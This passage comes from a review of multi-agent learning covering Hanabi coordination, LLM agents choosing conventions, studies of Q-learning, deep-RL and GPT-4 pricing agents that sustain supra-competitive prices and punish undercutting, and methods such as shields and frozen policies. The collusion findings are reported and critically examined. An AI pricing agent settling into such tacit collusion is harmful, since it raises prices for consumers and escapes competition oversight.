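| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Independent PPO, self-play only | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the players' conventions in its prompt | 9.91 | 0 |
| Imitation of human play only | 2.12 | 0 |

The proxies averaged 22.76 on their own. Off-belief learning came closest to that score and used no human data. It interprets a partner's past actions as if they had been chosen at random, so hints carry only their literal meaning and the agents have little chance to develop private codes. The gap between the mean and median for other-play suggests that it often coordinates well but sometimes fails completely. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played only 100 games, while the others played 1,000. The proxies represent players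 who share one family of conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to validate the proxies in games with people.

People also find it difficult to play with new partners. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents and a group of human experts played with people they had never met. Both agents outscored the experts, who had more than 500 hours of experience. The experts may have been at a disadvantage, since many advanced players prefer other versions of the game and usually play with people they know.

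Theory helps explain why knowing something about the partners is so useful. Bandyopadhyay (2025), in *Multi-Agent Autonomous Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence*, considers a population whose members are individually rational and cooperate reliably with one another. An agent that knows only this cannot determine a strategy that will work with every member, but it can learn one by watching members interact. Bandyopadhyay proves an upper bound on how much observation the agent needs.

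### Language models as partners

Agents built on language models face the same problem, although they can also use the meanings of words. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can switch a light on or leave it off as a signal, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to let the second player see the animal.

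"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" work equally well if both players agree. If each player picks one at random, their expected score is zero, so paying for a guaranteed score of 5 is better. But when different models played together, they often chose to signal, and their average scores were well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each model's written reasoning described its choice as the usual or natural one. Gemini coordinated successfully with itself. More capable models and longer reasoning did not reliably improve the results.

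With the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, all the models consistently chose the safe option. But the instruction made them too cautious in games where the players could have established a convention as they played.

Meaningful labels can solve the lever game, but they can also create a new disagreement. In one version, Hayler and colleagues gave one lever a slightly higher reward than the others (1.01) and marked a different lever with a big red arrow. They asked models to write programs that would play the game with independently written partners. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward. Each model's choice was easy to predict from its earlier runs, but their programs would have failed to coordinate with each other.

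## Pricing algorithms: simulations and market data

Economists and competition authorities want to predict what independent learners will do because such programs could affect market prices. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. A program that learns by trial and error might learn that it earns more when nobody cuts prices. Competition law usually targets explicit agreements, so it might not cover high prices that programs reach without communicating. Equilibrium theory alone can't predict whether prices will stay high, because repeated pricing resembles the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where both permanent defection and lasting cooperation can be equilibria.

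### Two Q-learners in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices simultaneously, period after period. Each unit costs 1 to produce. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, in which both firms charge 1.473 and earn 0.2229. If they maximised their joint profit like a monopolist, both would charge 1.925 and earn 0.3375. The "profit gain" locates the firms' average profit π between these two levels:

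Δ = (π − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229).

Each firm runs tabular Q-learning with γ = 0.95 and chooses among 15 prices, which range from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The state consists of both firms' prices in the previous period, so each table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The algorithms choose prices at random at first and explore less over time. No theorem guarantees that two such learners converge, so the researchers ended a run once neither greedy policy had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all runs met this criterion.

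Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average profit gain was between 70% and 90%. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, it was 85%, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.32 per firm. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts. High prices alone do not show collusion, because the programs may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. To test for punishment, the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program typically cut its price in response, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the firm that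 made it.

Two other checks support this interpretation. Punishment cannot deter a firm that cares little about the future, and at γ = 0.35 the profit gain was only 16%, up to 12 points of which could come from rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the list. The gain was also small when the programs could not remember past prices. In about half of the runs, each program's policy was a best response to the other's at the prices they reached, and the average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2%.

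Learning took 850,000 periods in a typical setting, which is 97 years if firms change prices every hour and about 19 months if they change them every minute. Firms could train their programs in a simulator first, but the programs would then meet rivals they had not trained with. When Calvano and colleagues put trained programs into new pairs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. Hanabi agents similarly score poorly with partners from other training runs. After further learning, the new pairs recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original training time.

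### Is it collusion?

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that these results give no cause for alarm. At γ = 0.95, all profits after period 165 together contribute less than 0.1% of a firm's discounted total. Until then the programs choose almost entirely at random, so the firm's discounted profit depends mainly on which prices the designer put on the list. Random choices from Calvano and colleagues' list earn 0.280 per period, which is already a profit gain of about 50%. Random choices from a list centred on the competitive price earn 0.172, less than the competitive profit.

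This objection depends on the discount factor, γ. A firm that changes its prices every hour would hardly discount its profits by 5% an hour, so its γ would be closer to 1. But den Boer and colleagues found that, in a version of the market with only the competitive and monopoly prices, the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as γ approached 1.

| | Firm 2 prices high | Firm 2 prices low |
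|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 prices high** | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Firm 1 prices low** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

At γ = 0.95, 43% of the runs reached an equilibrium in which the firms punish undercutting, 4% reached the equilibrium in which both always price low, and 53% ended with policies that were not in equilibrium. Yet both firms priced high about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices did not come from collusion in the economists' sense.

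Heavy exploration delays collusion in this game. While a rival chooses its prices mostly at random, its next price hardly depends on a firm's current price, so restraint earns the firm no reward. With the exploration schedule that den Boer and colleagues used, no collusive equilibrium exists before period 6,633, and the most common one, reached in 41% of runs, does not exist before period 12,308. Reducing exploration faster makes these equilibria exist earlier, but fewer runs then end in collusion.

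The response to a forced price cut can also mislead. Suppose both firms price low only after a period in which firm 1 alone priced low. If an experimenter forces firm 1 to cut its price, both firms price low in the next period and then return to the high price. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, and it costs firm 1 money. But firm 2 could price low forever without a response and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338, so the firms are not in equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues' best-response check would have exposed this pair, because firm 2 gives up about 8% of its possible profit. Their case for collusion therefore depends on both tests together, and is weaker for the runs that did not reach an equilibrium.

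The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* is more measured, concluding that it remains to be seen whether programs will collude on their own in practice. It adds that the simulated firms use the same algorithm with the same settings and price list, and start at the same moment. Real firms might need an explicit agreement to be so well synchronised.

### How failed learning can raise prices

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated programs that buy and sell a storable good, as battery operators do with electricity. The programs quickly learned to act as if they were colluding, and Abada and Lambin argue that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

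In the two-price game, this can happen even if the programs have no memory and ignore future profits, which makes punishment impossible. Suppose both programs start with an estimated profit of 0.30 for the low price and 0.25 for the high price, and the learning rate is 0.15. Both price low and earn 0.223, so their estimates for the low price fall. After seven rounds these estimates are below 0.25, and both programs switch to the high price at the same time. They now earn 0.338 each. Their estimates for the low price stay at about 0.25, although undercutting would earn 0.368. Once the estimate for the high price has risen to 0.338, a program would have to try undercutting nine times before it preferred the low price.

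Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza analysed this kind of mechanism in continuous time and showed that the programs' estimates can become coupled, so that the programs repeatedly switch to the more profitable actions together. The coupling disappears if the programs update their estimates for all actions at the same rate. In the example, a program that also calculated what the other price would have earned would soon estimate a higher profit for the low price, which is better whatever the rival does. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found in simulations that this type of updating led to competitive prices. However, the program must be given, or must estimate, how much it would have sold at prices it did not charge.

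In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues acknowledge that programs sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible, and examine how the amount and type of exploration affect this. Their 2020 experiments had shown that other design choices also matter. The programs colluded almost perfectly when every Q-value started at the same high number and they never explored at random. Adding more low prices to the available options reduced the profit gain, though it stayed above 60%. In Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, where firms take turns setting prices, Q-learners converged to collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly ended up in cycles that still kept prices above the competitive level.

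### Which equilibria can attract learners

Possnig's *Deep Learning to Collude* provides a more general theory, which covers independent learners that adjust continuous actions, such as prices, in ever smaller steps and can respond to a finite set of past conditions. They include some actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside an estimate of its value. The proof relates the path of learning to a differential equation. If an equilibrium attracts all nearby paths of this equation, the learners have a positive probability of ending at or very near it. If it repels paths in some direction, as the saddle points of linear quadratic games do, the learners have zero probability of settling there. They may also end up in a cycle.

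*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* applies this approach to firms that choose how much to produce. It gives conditions under which actor-critic agents can learn a two-state scheme. In one state they keep output low to raise prices, and in the other they punish each other with high output.

This theory could help identify markets in which collusion is impossible for a given type of learner, but where it gives collusion a "positive probability", that probability might be 1% or 99%. The equation depends on demand, costs and the firms' update rules, which an outsider may not know. For neural networks, the theorem assumes that the error in their estimates eventually becomes small and smooth, which standard training does not guarantee.

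### Deep learners and language models

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared tabular Q-learning with DQN, SAC and two versions of PPO. Each algorithm played against a copy of itself in three markets, with 50 seeds per market. In the standard market, the cheaper firm gets all the customers. The second market is similar, but each firm can serve at most 60% of the largest possible demand. The third has the same type of demand as Calvano and colleagues' market, so a small price difference shifts only some customers. The table gives the share of runs in which both firms settled near the competitive price.

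| Algorithm | Standard | Limited capacity | Gradual demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DQN | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| SAC | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| PPO, 15 prices | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| PPO, continuous prices | 46% | 0% | 76% |

In most of the other runs, both firms settled at similar prices above the competitive level. In some, they settled at clearly different prices, which Deng and colleagues attribute to poor exploration. Prices differed this way in 64% of the DQN runs in the standard market but never with PPO. When PPO kept prices high, they were closer to the competitive level than with the other algorithms. Deng and colleagues suggest that PPO explores better because it learns from its own current policy, but they did not test this explanation separately.

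The comparison has several limitations. Deng and colleagues classified runs by their prices without testing whether the firms punished undercutting, so some of the "collusive" runs may be failures to learn. They also chose the deep algorithms' settings by how quickly each found the competitive price in the third market against a rival that always charged it, which may have made competitive outcomes more likely there. Tabular Q-learning had a lower discount factor and ten times as many training steps, so the algorithms differed in more than their use of neural networks. With only 50 runs, a result of 76% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 63% to 86%.

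*By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that both PPO and DQN can learn to charge prices above the competitive level without being instructed to, so using PPO is not a reliable safeguard against such prices.

Language models weaken the objection that learning takes too long. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents reached high prices within a few hundred periods, without any training in that market. Small changes in the wording of their prompts also affected prices, which were lower when the prompt reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. An outsider would therefore need to know the firm's prompt as well as its model.

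### Petrol stations in Germany

Field studies of algorithmic pricing are rare, partly because firms seldom disclose what software they use. In 2020, Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but the researchers did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how large the changes were and how fast it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

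Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that do not. A station might buy it, for instance, because it expects local demand to grow. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt, since a decision at headquarters should depend less on conditions at one location.

Adopting the pricing software raised margins by an estimated 9% on average, but not at stations without a nearby competitor. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, those local monopolies should have benefited too. In areas with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which is consistent with programs slowly learning not to undercut each other.

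The evidence that the software weakened competition is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that it learned to collude is weaker, because the researchers never observed the programs. Both stations may have used software with fixed rules, or a supplier may have set up both programs similarly. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in a model based on data from online retailers that simple automated responses can raise prices without learned collusion. If a firm knows that its rival will match every price cut at once, it gains little by cutting its own price. The adoption dates are also estimates, so a station that changed its pricing for another reason could look like an adopter.

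### From these studies to a forecast

A simulation can prove that particular programs are able to keep prices high, and it lets researchers check whether undercutting would have been profitable. But how often programs keep prices high can change completely from one market to another. PPO with continuous prices competed in 76% of runs under gradual demand and in none under limited capacity. The German study measures an effect on real prices, but it averages over unknown programs, so it can't be used to predict what a new program would do, or what the same programs would do in a different industry.

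Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing software and test it in a replica of its market. This would remove the uncertainty about that firm's program, but the authority would also need the rivals' programs and a good model of demand. Deng and colleagues tested each algorithm only against itself, but real competitors may use different ones. The re-matching experiment showed that a program's profits depend on which rival it trained with, even when the algorithms are identical. Prices that were competitive at first may also rise later if the programs keep learning after the test.

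## What can be predicted by measurement when no theorem applies

When no convergence theorem covers a system, developers can still test it, block its dangerous actions or stop it from learning further. Each method supports a narrower claim than a convergence theorem would. Researchers have also begun to use tests of single language-model agents to forecast how groups of them will behave.

### Repeated runs

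If a training procedure fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%, so 300 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1%, at 95% confidence. The limit after n runs without a failure is roughly 3/n, so showing that fewer than one run in 10,000 fails takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure among 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

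The limit holds only for the procedure and conditions tested. If a run fails and the developers change the code, the count starts again because the earlier successes came from a different procedure. Similarly, running one trained policy for 30,000 episodes without a failure limits that policy's failure rate to about one episode in 10,000, but it reveals very little about what the next training run will produce.

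When a system has several agents, the test conditions for each agent include its partners. Suppose a system has four roles, and the developers train ten copies of the agent for each role with different seeds, which gives 10,000 possible line-ups. If every line-up succeeds, treating the tests as independent gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. But the tests aren't independent, because the line-ups share copies. Ten good copies for one role are still compatible with up to 26% of that role's training runs producing an agent that ruins any team it joins. A team of newly trained agents could therefore fail far more often than 0.03% of the time.

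At most ten of the 10,000 line-ups can be chosen so that no two share a copy, and 300 such line-ups would require 1,200 trained agents. Testing all the combinations can still reveal agents that work well with some partners but not others, but these tests don't cover partners from another developer, no matter how many are run.

### Trained best responses

To test for exploitability, developers can freeze every policy except one agent's and train a new policy for that agent. This is an ordinary single-agent problem. If the new policy earns more reward than the old one, the difference is a lower bound on what the agent could gain by deviating.

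A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses scissors 40% of the time and rock and paper 30% each loses 0.1 per game on average to an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing scissors against this player earns 0 on average, and always playing paper loses 0.1, so a search that tried only those two strategies would find no weakness. A search in a larger game can miss the best response in the same way, so failing to find a weakness never gives an upper bound on how much the player can lose on average.

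Repeating the search provides limited reassurance, because the chance that an attempt finds an existing weakness is unknown and may be close to zero for a particular network or training method. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of finding the weakness, five attempts would all miss it only about once in 400 times.

The lower bound can also be wrong if testers use the same games to select an opponent and to measure its success. Suppose they train 50 opponents, each with a 50% chance of winning any game, and let each play 100 games. The best record will typically be about 61 wins, which could be mistaken for evidence of a weakness in the tested agent. Playing new games with the selected opponent removes this bias.

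Training one opponent at a time also misses what several agents could gain by switching together. In the stag hunt, if both players hunt hare, neither gains by switching alone, but each gains 1 if both switch to stag.

A computer can calculate the answer exactly when the rules are known and the game is small enough to work through completely. It weights each position by how likely the frozen policies are to lead there, then works backwards to find the best action in every situation that the responding player can distinguish. The result is both an upper and a lower bound. Rudolph and colleagues did this for their five games, but Go is far too large for this method.

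### Shields

A runtime shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any that could lead to an unsafe state. It relies on an explicit model of the environment, and its guarantee does not depend on what the agent has learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) described the method for single agents.

Suppose a cart is driving towards a wall. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. From speed 3, it needs 2 + 1 = 3 more cells to stop. A cart at speed 3 with two cells left has not yet hit the wall, but no action can prevent the collision.

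The designer finds such states in advance by starting with a list of collisions and repeatedly adding each state where every available action could lead to one already listed. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a listed state. Here it would let the cart speed up to 3 only if at least six cells remained, three for the move and three for stopping.

This guarantee holds from the first step of training, even for a network with random weights. It fails if the model leaves out something that can happen. On a wet floor where the cart needs twice the distance to stop, the same shield would allow a crash. The guarantee covers only safety, so a cart that never moves would satisfy it.

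With several agents, a shield for one of them has to allow for anything the others might do. In a narrow corridor, a robot may have no safe action at all if another robot can always drive into it. To address this, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly et al., 2021) introduced shields that coordinate several agents. Its centralised shield checks the agents' joint action and corrects it if necessary. The computation required grows quickly with the number of agents, since four robots on a map of 100 cells have up to 100 million joint positions.

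Their alternative, factored shielding, divides the problem among several shields, each responsible for only some of the agents at any time. A shield for 25 cells and two robots covers at most 625 joint positions. In their experiments, both methods kept the agents safe during training without making the learned policies worse, and factored shielding scaled better to more agents. Both methods require every agent to accept the shields' corrections. A warehouse operator can arrange this for its own robots, but a firm cannot impose it on its competitors' pricing programs.

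### Freezing the policies

Developers can also freeze a policy after training, so the agent no longer learns and the policy in use is the one they tested. If they freeze every agent's policy and the environment's rules stay fixed, learning no longer makes the environment non-stationary, and developers can estimate long-run averages by running the system.

The system can still be unstable. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon appeared to be pricing a book about flies by fixed rules that involved no learning. One set its price at 0.998 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost more than $23 million.

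Freezing one agent also does not stop others from changing. An adversary can train against a fixed policy for as long as it needs to, as happened in the attack on KataGo. A frozen agent cannot adapt to new partners either. When Calvano and colleagues put trained pricing programs into new pairs, the programs lost profits and recovered most of them only by learning again.

In *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) describe a robot arm that always picks up the same type of object at the same place on a factory line. A frozen policy would probably fail if the object or its position changed. They conclude that frozen agents suit only strictly regulated, static environments, and they expect most important applications to need some continued learning. Language-model agents are a partial exception, because they can respond to new information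 in their prompts while their weights stay fixed.

### Testing systems that keep changing

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, treats groups of agents that continue to learn as a central concern. It argues that studying only equilibria can miss risks that arise while agents adapt to one another, including feedback loops, cycles, chaos and abrupt changes in behaviour after a small change in the system.

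The evidence is uneven. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. As an example of cycles, Hammond and colleagues cite work on second-price auctions, where a bidder normally does best by bidding what an item is worth to it. Automated bidders that adapt to one another may never settle on such bids. The evidence for chaos comes from idealised learning models, and Hammond and colleagues know of no case in frontier AI systems. They also acknowledge that most research on unstable dynamics has used small, abstract games.

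Hammond and colleagues criticise testing AI systems in isolation. They recommend testing each agent with a wide range of other agents, including hostile ones, and checking whether groups have dangerous capabilities that their members lack. They also call for open-ended simulations and for studies of how well such tests match real deployments. Without those studies, a failure rate measured in simulation applies only to the simulated partners.

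Agents from competing developers may meet in use, but the developers may not want to share them before release, which would make joint testing difficult. The report suggests that governments could coordinate joint tests, for example through their AI safety institutes. It also notes that the standard documentation for AI models describes a single system that was frozen before deployment. For agents that keep learning, it points to "reward reports", which track how a system changes over time.

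The report suggests that regulators could require safety-critical systems already in use to pause, or return to earlier policies, when their behaviour crosses a set threshold. Regulators could also limit how many agents interact, or how large and frequent their learning updates are. The report does not test these proposals. Limiting the size of updates may not be enough, because in theory smaller updates slow the drift away from equilibrium in matching pennies but do not reverse it. Monitoring could use diagnostics such as the Lyapunov estimates of Rudd-Jones and colleagues, although these describe only the runs already observed.

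### From single agents to groups of language models

Forecasting is more direct for language-model agents with fixed weights. A researcher can describe a situation to one agent many times, estimate the probability of each response, and simulate a group by drawing responses with these probabilities. The forecast can fail if the agents respond to something the test left out.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and gain points if their choices match. The agents remember their recent interactions. The choices they made before they had any memories often did not predict the group's eventual choice well. For instance, single agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

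Measuring the response to every possible memory solved this problem, and simulations based on those measurements closely matched groups of actual language-model agents. However, the number of measurements grows quickly with memory length. With two words, an agent that remembers five interactions has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible memories, and one that remembers ten has about a million. The outcome also depends on group size. In large enough groups that reached agreement, the same word always won, but the size required ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

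In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), the agents have no memory and see the opinions of everyone else in the group. For most combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted the probability that an agent chooses opinion A:

P = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where m is the share of the group that holds A minus the share that holds B. The parameter β measures conformity, and h measures the agent's own bias towards A.

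With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time, but if 95% of a large group starts with B, the formula predicts that about 94% will continue to hold it. With h = 0.3, an agent in a divided group chooses A 77% of the time, and the group that starts with B moves to A. Raising the single-agent result from 69% to 77% therefore reverses the group forecast. De Marzo and colleagues tested the predicted boundary on 20 pairs of opinions for each model, starting groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion the model disfavoured. The boundary correctly separated the groups that kept that opinion from those that switched.

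On a social network, agents see only their own contacts. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents that were told how many of their contacts had shared a political post and then decided whether to share it. For each of four posts, they first tested single agents with up to 155 contacts, asking 200 times for each combination of the number of contacts and the number who had shared the post. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

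Agents in the network decide again whenever another contact shares the post. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the probabilities of sharing after one contact has shared, after two have, and so on, the probability of having shared by the time m contacts have done so is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

With probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, for example, this is 0.64 after three contacts. Forecasts from a network model using such probabilities closely matched the full simulations, although two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

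When Baumann and Starnini instead averaged the responses over different numbers of contacts, the predicted final percentage of agents that shared the post was off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points in networks with a few highly connected agents. The error was zero when every agent had the same number of contacts. They could not correct the error with a factor based on the network alone, because the size of the error, and sometimes its direction, depended on the post.

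The detailed forecast's success is unsurprising, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers varied in the tests. The experiment also used only one small language model and one prompt. Forecasts are least reliable near a tipping point, where a small error in the measured response can change whether a post is predicted to reach most of the network.

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to opinion changes in groups of agents. They ran 9,600 communities, each with 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. They report that their model, given only the initial opinions, beat standard baselines on new questions and worked on new types of network.

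*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed 9,455 of these communities using simpler models. Adding the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of individual decisions in all 16 settings, but the benefit for group forecasts depended on the test conditions. One reason is that a simulated group acts on its own earlier predictions, so errors can build up.

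A bound in Itkin's paper shows that accurate predictions of individual decisions guarantee little about the accuracy of a group forecast. Suppose every decision by the 32 agents over eight rounds is a fair coin toss, but the model gives one side a probability of 52.2%. The bound then allows an error of up to 0.70 in the group's average opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1. The actual error may be much smaller, but only a test of the group forecast can show that. The test should also include simple alternatives. In one of Itkin's experiments, a two-state model fitted to the first three rounds beat a more detailed network model that was also given those rounds.

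The agents in all these studies had fixed weights. If agents kept training on their own interactions, their responses would change, and researchers would have to measure them again after each substantial update. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries per post, and the query count grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.
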